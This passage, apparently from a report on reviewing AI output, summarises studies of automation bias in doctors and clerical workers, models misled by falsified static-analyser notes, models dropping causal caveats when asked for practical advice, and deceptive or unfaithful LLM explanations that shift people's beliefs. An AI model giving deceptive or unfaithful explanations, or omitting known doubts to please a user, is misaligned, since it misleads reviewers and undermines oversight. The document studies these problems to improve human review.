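AI investigators often rely on output from other tools, and that output may be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* tested what happens when it is, using 916 pairs of C or C++ functions. Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and the same function after developers had fixed it. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits, most of them with notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The researchers falsified some notes to claim either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

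The false assurances lowered accuracy much more than the false alarms did. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model found 75 per cent of the flawed functions when it had true notes and 64 per cent when it had false assurances about the same operations. The drop was 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79 per cent of the fixed functions after a false alarm and 67 per cent after true notes, because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

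In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. It could usually refute both when the researchers asked it to check each claim in a separate request, refuting 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances. It disputed fewer assurances in the audits because an assurance gives it a reason to move on, whereas an alarm prompts it to look at the code. People make a similar mistake, called an error of commission, when they accept an automated aid's advice instead of checking it.

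Telling the model to be careful did not reliably fix the problem. Relabelling the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 percentage points on the functions where the researchers first tried it, but only from 38 to 45 per cent on new functions, which could be chance. Checking the notes in a separate request and showing the model which ones had failed worked better, and raised detection from 54 to 66 per cent on unseen code. A second model improved by six points, which could also be chance. The experiment used short functions, and anyone could refute the false notes by reading the code, so models may trust a real tool's mistaken guarantees even more.

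The evidence available to the agent at the booking site included a similar assurance that nobody had released new code that evening. This was true, but it made it easy to stop looking for other changes, such as the maintenance job.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* found a similar pattern in business advice. It used six scenarios, each describing a correlation that doesn't establish a cause. In one, companies that use AI agents hold fewer meetings, but they may have bought the agents because they had already decided to cut meetings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered every scenario 20 times, for 480 answers in all. Ten of the 20 answers were to a request for an academic examination of the causal relationships, and ten were to a request for advice that a manager could present at a meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific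 problem, such as reverse causation or a missing control group.

Between 92 and 100 per cent of the academic answers were cautious, but only 7 to 18 per cent of the practical ones were. Nearly all the cautious practical answers came from the one scenario that asked how the company should judge the matter. In the other five, where the manager wanted a recommendation or help in presenting one, only one answer out of 200 was cautious. In a follow-up experiment, the researcher replied to the practical answers with one sentence asking the model to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships. After that, 73 to 100 per cent of the answers were cautious, depending on the model.

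The comparison mainly shows that these models raise causal doubts when asked and seldom do otherwise. It doesn't isolate the effect of a helpful tone, because the academic framing explicitly asked for causal scrutiny. The evidence is also limited because every scenario concerned companies adopting AI, all the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own. The author scored 50 answers by hand and agreed with Claude's scores on 90 per cent of them.

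The official with the infusion-pump reports can easily apply this lesson. A model asked to pick out staffing factors will probably list some, but if the official then asks whether the figures show that temporary nurses cause errors, it may well respond that it lacks the number of set-ups those nurses perform.

### Bug reports that somebody has to read

Somebody has to investigate a reported software flaw to find out whether it is real. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source tool for transferring data that a small team maintains. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that about 5 per cent of the security reports curl had received by early July were genuine vulnerabilities, and that about 20 per cent of them looked like AI-generated junk. The 5 per cent includes reports from people as well as AI, so it doesn't measure how often AI is right. Each report took three or four people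 half an hour or more, so the team spent at least 30 hours of work per real flaw. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Anthropic arranged for outside security firms to check findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software. In a 2026 update, it reported that reviewers, nearly all from those firms, had checked about 1,750 findings that its model had rated high or critical. They confirmed about 91 per cent as real flaws, but only 62 per cent as high or critical. A maintainer who prioritised by the model's ratings would therefore have treated many lesser flaws as urgent.

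The two confirmation rates aren't comparable, because curl counted everything strangers sent in, while Anthropic counted serious-looking findings from one strong model. The more useful difference is who checked the findings. Anthropic paid for checking before a maintainer saw the report, whereas curl's maintainers had to do it themselves.

### Choosing between research proposals

Nobody can check the quality of a research proposal against a known answer, as they can with the cause of an outage or a reproducible software flaw. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs of proposals, the best model picked the one experts had preferred 60 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that a human would do so 77 per cent of the time.

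Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is about 55. Someone tossing a coin would get at least that many about one time in 25, and the best of several coin-tossers would do it more often, so the result is only weak evidence that the model had any judgment. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, which on so few pairs doesn't mean that the model prefers bad research. The rerun gives no sign that general progress in AI has improved this skill.

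A person disagreed with the expert labels on almost a quarter of the pairs, which suggests that many of the labels are debatable and that a model could lose points for a reasonable choice. The labels also record experts' opinions of the proposals, which may not match how the research would turn out.

On this evidence, a research group should not let a model decide which proposals go ahead, or skip human review because a model approved a proposal. Models are better suited to narrower checks whose answers a person can verify, such as whether a cited result exists or whether the proposed experiment could come out differently if the hypothesis were false.

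## Experiments on people who check automated advice

A wrong finding does harm only if a reviewer lets it through. To measure how often reviewers do this, researchers give people some correct advice and some deliberately wrong advice, then compare how well they perform with each. Many of the most useful experiments involve doctors, who, like on-call engineers, must find a cause from incomplete evidence.

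### Doctors who get wrong advice

The usual benchmark is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81 to 25 per cent among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

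The radiologists never graded the images without a suggestion, as Diagnostic Imaging pointed out. The gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway even very experienced specialists, but not how often this will happen in a hospital.

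Like the agent at the booking site, a language model used in diagnosis gives a person a written recommendation to weigh. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

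The physicians given faulty recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. They put the right diagnosis first in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group. Only half of the cases contained an error, so accuracy probably fell by more in those cases than the average suggests. Physicians who had taken the course still did worse when the recommendations were faulty. The course may have helped them, but as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

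In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4 Turbo generate 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked and edited. To make sure that the difficulty of the cases could not explain the result, they used two versions of each report, one with a sound AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate that was off by at least 33 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) each saw one version of each case.

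Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77 per cent of cases when the estimate was sound and 45 per cent when it was misleading. In the malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent. The accuracy of residents in their last two years, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging, hardly changed, at 91 per cent with sound estimates and 89 per cent with misleading ones. They also recognised the misleading estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while the junior residents gave them 3. But each group had only ten residents, and an estimate that is off by 33 points is easier to spot than a subtle mistake.

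Those are all errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews measured errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In the cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have erred in the first of the two ways Skitka described, by never looking at the other evidence rather than by looking at it and discounting it. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors, but unlike Dratsch's, it also had readers examine the same cases without AI.

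People make the same mistake with advice from humans. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled for some as coming from an AI and for others as coming from a human expert. The advice misled both groups about equally.

### Errors that people correct and errors they let through

Much checking of AI output resembles clerical work more than diagnosis. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. Half also had to supply the right value for any figure they marked incorrect.

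The workers with this extra task objected less often, so they let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the workers who only had to click, and a fuller statistical model showed no difference. The extra effort therefore made people less willing to object, but no worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

That can still be a bad tradeoff for a review gate. In the company with 1,000 proposals a month, a harmful change does 200 times as much harm as a sound one does good, so the company should accept many extra false rejections to catch one more harmful change. An approval screen that requires one click to approve and three paragraphs to reject encourages reviewers to approve instead.

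The type of error mattered much more than the extra task. Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that broke the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. In one case the supposed AI figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21 per cent of workers accepted it. The surge theory at the booking site would belong with the hard errors, because every number matched its source and the engineer could find the mistake only by thinking about what the numbers meant.

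### Whether expertise protects people

Experience reduced the bias in both breast-imaging experiments and in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 scans with and without AI. Some scans contained a harmless feature that the AI had marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

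Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspect that much of the automation bias found in studies comes from the choice of participants and tasks. They count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four studies without it had experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the studies with bias used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that combined experts with realistic tasks did find bias, but much less of it. Many of the studies with strong bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. The survey's groups add up to ten studies with bias, although its stated total is nine.

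The medical experiments are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this argument. In Dratsch's experiment, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the advice was wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche could reply that no patient was waiting for the result, so the radiologists had little more reason to check than an online worker does. Researchers could settle this only by introducing wrong advice into real care, which would be unethical.

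Trials in real clinics offer only indirect evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes one in which only some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' notes apart, so the physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale. The test doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

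Most other research offers little evidence about experts either way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. For now, it's reasonable to expect an engineer who knows a system well to catch more errors than a new colleague, but unwise to assume the engineer will catch most of them. An expert can also be a novice in a particular review, such as when a database specialist has to approve a finding about network routing.

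### Rewards and distrust

Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, though it should have helped if people were failing to check because they had no reason to. They offered half of their workers £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10 per cent. The bonus was small and most workers could not expect to win it, but the researchers also suspect that the workers were already trying hard and found some of the tables too difficult, and money doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to see the error.

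Attitudes to AI predicted performance better. About 1,200 of Beck's workers had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical workers caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

Four of the seven figures that counted towards a worker's score were wrong, and a suspicious person does well when most of the advice is bad, so the result doesn't mean that companies should hire sceptics for every review. If one proposal in 200 is harmful, the same suspicion mostly stops sound changes. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't establish why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little, but one explanation its researchers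 proposed is that the physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

Good advice can help. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* found that 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses more accurately after consulting a chatbot than before. A review procedure therefore has to get people to reject bad advice while still accepting good advice. A test that measures only one of these can make a useless procedure look effective.

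### Deciding before seeing the answer

The most common proposal is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. They can then compare the two, and are less likely to adopt the AI's advice without noticing a conflict. This is a **cognitive forcing function**, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. The idea came from medicine and aviation. Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021) made it popular in AI research by showing that such steps could reduce overreliance more than explanations did.

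Ziadeh and Knoche report that, in several of the studies they reviewed, people who formed a hypothesis before consulting the AI used it more appropriately and decided more accurately. A newer study shows that people who decide first can still learn from the AI. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents grade mammograms of 223 breasts. Four weeks later, the residents saw the images again with the AI's output and their own earlier grades. They changed 9.7 per cent of their grades. Of the readings that expert radiologists considered suspicious, the residents flagged 72 per cent at first and 82 per cent after seeing the AI's output. Nobody looked at the images a second time without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The researchers also didn't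 plant wrong advice, so the study doesn't measure how well a first answer protects against it.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In 2014, a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues, cited in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), found forcing strategies ineffective against biases in doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Raees and Papangelis also found mixed results across methods of improving reliance, including explanations. Seven of the studies they reviewed reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no explicit effect.

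Giving a first answer can also make people reluctant to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) studied 27 participants and examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch, even after controlling for whether the AI was right. Confidence can therefore lead a reviewer to reject good advice as well as bad.

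An AI that knows the reviewer's first answer can argue against it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that told people why their own choice was worse than the AI's. People who decided first and then saw such an explanation relied on wrong advice about as much as people who had not decided first. The researchers suggest that the rebuttal was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first. A company that asks engineers for a first answer should therefore not show it to the agent until the agent has finished writing its post.

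The main drawback of deciding first is the time it takes. If the engineer at the booking site has to investigate the whole outage before opening the agent's post, the company gains little from the agent. In a quicker version, the engineer looks at the alarm and the raw measurements for two or three minutes, then gives one likely cause and a confidence rating. This probably won't work as well as a full independent diagnosis.

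The first answer also lets a company measure overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that a person who agrees with an AI might have given the same answer anyway, so only cases in which the two first disagreed are informative. Giving a first answer also provides practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall, but it is what one would expect if people lose a skill they stop using.

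### Pauses and partial answers

A pause is simpler than asking the reviewer for a first answer. The screen shows the finding but keeps the approval button inactive for, say, a minute. The delay is meant to get the reviewer to think before approving.

Beck's timing data suggest that extra time helps only if people use it to do something useful. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on correct ones, and time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. In the fuller statistical model, slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The workers chose their own pace, so these data don't test the effect of a forced pause.

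Pauses that give people a task look more promising. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection, together with explanations, reduced overreliance and improved decisions about who had diabetes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that overreliance also fell in Buçinca's work when people had to say why a suggestion might be wrong. But the steps that worked best were often the most frustrating. That matters at a review gate, because an engineer who has to justify the same type of harmless configuration change forty times a month will soon paste in the same justification every time.

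An AI can also give people part of an answer and leave them to finish it. They have to understand the first part to complete the rest, so they may notice a mistake. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers when given a partial solution than when given no explanation, and less likely still when given the complete solution. This result supports showing reviewers all of an agent's working rather than only part of it.

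### Warnings that say which answer to doubt

A warning that tells reviewers which recommendation to doubt is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, which is easy to give but also easy to ignore. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of such a specific warning with 72 physicians who had completed AI training. The trial again used six written cases with errors in three of the recommendations, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

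The physicians with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the inserted errors lowered scores about as much as those in the earlier Pakistani trial, the warnings recovered roughly half of the loss. That comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians.

The light served partly as a second opinion, giving physicians new information about each case, so the trial doesn't show that a reminder to be careful would have helped. It also doesn't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. A company that copies the design would still face correlated misses, since three models may all give a green light to the same plausible mistake. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the light would then have less reason to look. A red light on sound advice would add to false rejections. Running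 the models costs little compared with an engineer's time, so the design is worth trying on a company's own past incidents before it becomes part of a gate.

### A second reader and somebody to answer to

Many screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram. A second reader helps if they notice what the first missed. If a colleague's wrong opinion misleads a doctor as much as a machine's does, as the experiment with advice from a supposed human expert suggests, the second reader should not see the first reader's verdict, and preferably should not see the AI's either until they have recorded their own.

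The largest test of double reading, meaning reading by two trained people, was a Swedish trial summarised by Sánchez. It assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for double reading, and took 44 per cent less work. When cancers that appeared before the next screening are included, double reading caught 73.8 per cent and missed about a quarter, while AI-supported reading caught 80.5 per cent with equally few false alarms.

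The trial weakens the assumption that a second human is always the best second check. However, it didn't measure how much a second person adds to a first, and finding a suspicious spot on an image is a narrower task than judging an argument about an outage. In the earlier example, the company with 1,000 proposals would have lost money on a second engineer who tended to miss the same hard cases as the first. The company would do better to reserve independent second reviews for changes that nobody can undo.

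Reviewers may also check more carefully if they expect to explain their decision to a third person, because they have to find reasons that would satisfy that person. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch said that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias, but his experiment didn't test this. Beck's bonus is a poor test of it, since a worker can lose a bonus without having to justify an answer.

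Accountability can also make reviewers too cautious. If an engineer has to explain every approval that went wrong but never has to explain a rejection, rejecting is the safe choice, and false rejections will rise. It would be fairer to ask for reasons for both approvals and rejections. Sánchez reports that the ethicist Sokol recommends that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation with a reason other than that the system produced it, and should record that reason.

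### Rare errors and planted ones

In all of these experiments, errors were much more common than in a typical review queue. The advice was wrong for 30 per cent of Dratsch's test images and for half of the cases in the trials with physicians, but only one proposal in 200 is harmful in the worked example. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the **prevalence effect**. One reason, as Caruso and colleagues noted, is that people then want more evidence before they report a target.

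A simple model shows how much damage that can do. Suppose a reviewer gives each proposal a suspicion score. Sound proposals score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects everything above a threshold. If p is the share of proposals that are harmful, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

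1 + ½·ln((1 − p)/p)

When half of the proposals are harmful, the threshold is 1 and the reviewer misses 16 per cent of the harmful ones. When one in ten is harmful, the threshold rises to 2.1 and the reviewer misses 54 per cent. At one in 200, it rises to 3.6 and the reviewer misses 95 per cent. The reviewer is equally able to tell harmful proposals from sound ones in all three cases. The threshold rises because approving nearly everything produces the fewest mistakes when nearly everything is sound.

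But a missed harmful proposal costs the company $200,000, while a false rejection costs $1,000. To minimise losses, the reviewer should multiply the odds in the formula by the ratio of the two costs, which gives 1 + ½·ln((1 − p)·B/(p·L)). With the company's figures, the threshold comes back down to almost exactly 1. The reviewer should be as suspicious as if half of the proposals were harmful, even though months may pass without anybody noticing a harmful one. Few people can stay that suspicious from an instruction alone, especially if colleagues complain about each false rejection and nobody mentions the harmful changes that got through. Drifting attention, which Dewis and colleagues thought explained more of the effect, adds misses that no threshold can prevent, though shorter review sessions may help with those.

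The company can make harmful proposals less rare by planting proposals it knows to be faulty in the review queue and revealing them afterwards. Suppose the reviewer sees only the 200 riskiest proposals a month, four of them harmful. Adding 20 planted ones raises the harmful share from 2 to 11 per cent and, at $150 a review, costs $3,000 a month. Eleven per cent is still only about the lower of the two rates that Dewis and colleagues tested, so planting errors would reduce the prevalence effect but not remove it.

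Encountering errors may not be enough to make people careful. Beck and colleagues gave some workers three wrong figures at the start and others three correct ones, and the two groups did equally well on the remaining seven. Faulty proposals probably make reviewers more careful only if the reviewers learn of the fault soon after deciding.

Planted errors also measure the catch rate, though slowly. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the observed rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The same rate after five months and 100 planted errors would narrow the range to about 50 to 70 per cent. The choice of errors matters at least as much as the number. On Beck's task, a company that planted misspelt numbers would have measured a catch rate of 82 per cent, and one that planted misapplied definitions would have measured 31 per cent. The best source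 of errors to plant is past incidents in which a plausible diagnosis turned out to be wrong. The release system must also block planted changes from going into operation, since some reviewers will approve them.

### What a review form would ask

These results suggest using a short form of questions for changes where a mistake would have serious consequences. The order of the questions matters because the first one is useless once the reviewer has read the agent's conclusion.

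1. *From the alarm and the raw data, what do you think happened, and how sure are you from 1 to 5?* The agent's post stays hidden until the reviewer answers, and the agent never sees the answer.
2. *If the agent's finding were wrong, what would look different? Check it and attach the result.* The finding now appears, along with any automated warning about it. At the booking site, the engineer would attach the count of customer requests.
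3. *Name one relevant source that the agent did not use or mention, and say what you found there.* This is meant for errors of omission. The director with the infusion-pump summary would have to open some of the original reports, and might come across the silent alarms.
4. *If you changed your mind, why?* Cîrlig and colleagues gave their residents a useful set of answers: the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI over their own judgment, or some other reason. Anyone who chooses the second answer should pass the proposal to a colleague.
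5. *Would this change still be acceptable if the finding turned out to be wrong, and how would you undo it?* Four extra servers pass this test easily, while deleting old booking records does not.
6. *Approve or reject, with one sentence of reasons.* Both choices take the same effort, and a named person reads a sample of the reasons.

For a change that nobody can undo, a second reviewer fills in a blank copy before seeing the first one.

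The form would take perhaps ten or fifteen minutes, which is negligible for a national rule about infusion pumps but too long for a reversible stopgap during an outage. The engineer at 02:25 could add the servers straight away and fill in the form the next morning, before anyone makes the larger database permanent or records a surge in demand as the cause.

The evidence for the separate questions comes from experiments with mammograms, written medical cases and emissions tables, and no one has tested the questions together. A company could do so fairly cheaply by giving half of its reviewers the form and the other half the usual approval button, planting the same errors in both queues, and comparing catch rates, false rejections and minutes spent.

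## Experiments on explanations that persuade

To measure how an explanation affects reviewers, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only the explanation. A useful explanation leads people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If people accept more of both, the explanation has made them more likely to agree without improving their judgement.

### The same prediction with different arguments

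In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 320 online participants. Half of them decided whether secondary-school students had passed a course, using facts such as study time and absences. The other half decided whether people in a US census earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were right in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and the prompt. A quarter saw only the predictions. The others also read the model's explanations, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

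The researchers used only cases in which the model made the same prediction in all three styles, so the tone of an explanation carried no information about whether the prediction was right. The explanations were also similar in length and reading level.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large 44 per cent of the time), although the researchers had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance on the model and reduce accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase with mildly persuasive text fell just short of significance, and the extremely persuasive text did not raise reliance most, perhaps because its exaggerated and manipulative language put readers off. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely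 persuasive text, even though timing began only when the whole text was on the screen.

A reviewer can notice a sales pitch and discount it, but people in this experiment followed the neutral style most. The agent's post at the booking site was closer to that style, with four clear paragraphs and a graph.

An exploratory analysis traced much of the extra reliance to cases in which the model was wrong. People who saw only the prediction could partly tell good predictions from bad ones, and followed the good ones more often. Those who also read an explanation were less able to tell them apart. Of the 80 people in each group, 24 were more accurate than the model when they saw the prediction alone and 25 when they also read a neutral explanation (30 and 31 per cent), compared with 18 and 19 in the persuasive groups (23 and 24 per cent). This difference is weak evidence, because even after pooling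 the groups into two pairs, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight.

It may seem odd that people followed a mostly correct model more often without becoming more accurate. Let a be the share of predictions that are right. Suppose an explanation raises the rate at which people follow right predictions by u and wrong ones by w. With only two possible answers, accuracy changes by

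a·u − (1 − a)·w

If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, and explanations raise people's acceptance of both its right and wrong answers by five percentage points, accuracy improves by two points, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. Accuracy falls only if acceptance of wrong answers rises more than 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a review gate, though, because a harmful approval costs far more than a sound one gains. Suppose explanations make the engineer at the company with 1,000 proposals a month approve five percentage points more of both sound and harmful proposals. The extra sound changes are worth $49,750 and the extra harmful ones cost $50,000, so the company is no better off even though the engineer has become more accurate. If the approval rate for harmful proposals rises by ten points instead of five, the company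 loses about $50,000 a month.

The participants were not experts and could not look anything up. A table of facts about a student is not enough to determine whether the student passed, so participants could only judge the argument. The explanations were also written in good faith, and each was a single text rather than a conversation.

People can find an explanation convincing without acting on it. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and colleagues, who turned technical explanations of a model's predictions into written stories. General readers found the stories more convincing at least 90 per cent of the time, but the stories did not change whether readers' decisions agreed with the AI's. A company that asks its engineers whether they like the agent's write-ups will therefore learn little about how the write-ups affect approvals.

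### Confidence without better judgement

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from three language models and estimated the chance that each was right. On the multiple-choice questions, the models were right only 50 to 55 per cent of the time, and people generally overestimated their accuracy.

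The researchers then measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers gave 75 to 78 per cent, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 59 to 60 per cent. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

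In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Some answers came with no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Participants' confidence in the answers rose with length, but their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones did not improve, at 54 per cent for long explanations and 57 per cent for answers without reasons.

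Expressions of doubt had a strong effect, which suggests that matching a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence would be an easy improvement. In responses where the two happened to match, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. But their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, because most participants knew too little to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 per cent of the time. A reviewer who is told that a finding is doubtful therefore also needs evidence they can check.

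A false claim can do more harm when it comes with an argument. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a wrong explanation added another 0.32. Wrong explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than wrong labels alone did.

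Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that novelty and emotional content may explain the result. People's initial ratings may also matter. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much when the AI correctly calls it false, but can raise it a lot when the AI argues that it is true. The result therefore doesn't establish that deceptive explanations are better arguments.

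People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines after such an explanation. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a fluent explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the logic was faulty than when it was sound. Logic counted as faulty if the reasons would not have established the conclusion even if they were true. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. A reviewer can check the logic of an agent's post in the same way, using only the post itself. At the booking site, for example, the fact that database requests doubled does not imply that the number of customers doubled.

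Researchers can get the labels wrong too. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), also used trivia questions. One of its published examples treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake does not affect the results in the 2025 paper, which concern only the headlines.

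### Faithful explanations and ones that only sound good

An explanation is **faithful** if it describes how the system actually reached its answer. A faithful explanation may not be persuasive, and the answer may still be wrong. The booking agent may have blamed a surge because two lines rose together. If so, its post was faithful and well written but wrong, and the engineer could have found the mistake by examining the reasoning. An explanation is unfaithful if, for example, the system took its answer from a log of past incidents and added a graph to support it. A reviewer could then check every reason given without examining what the system relied on.

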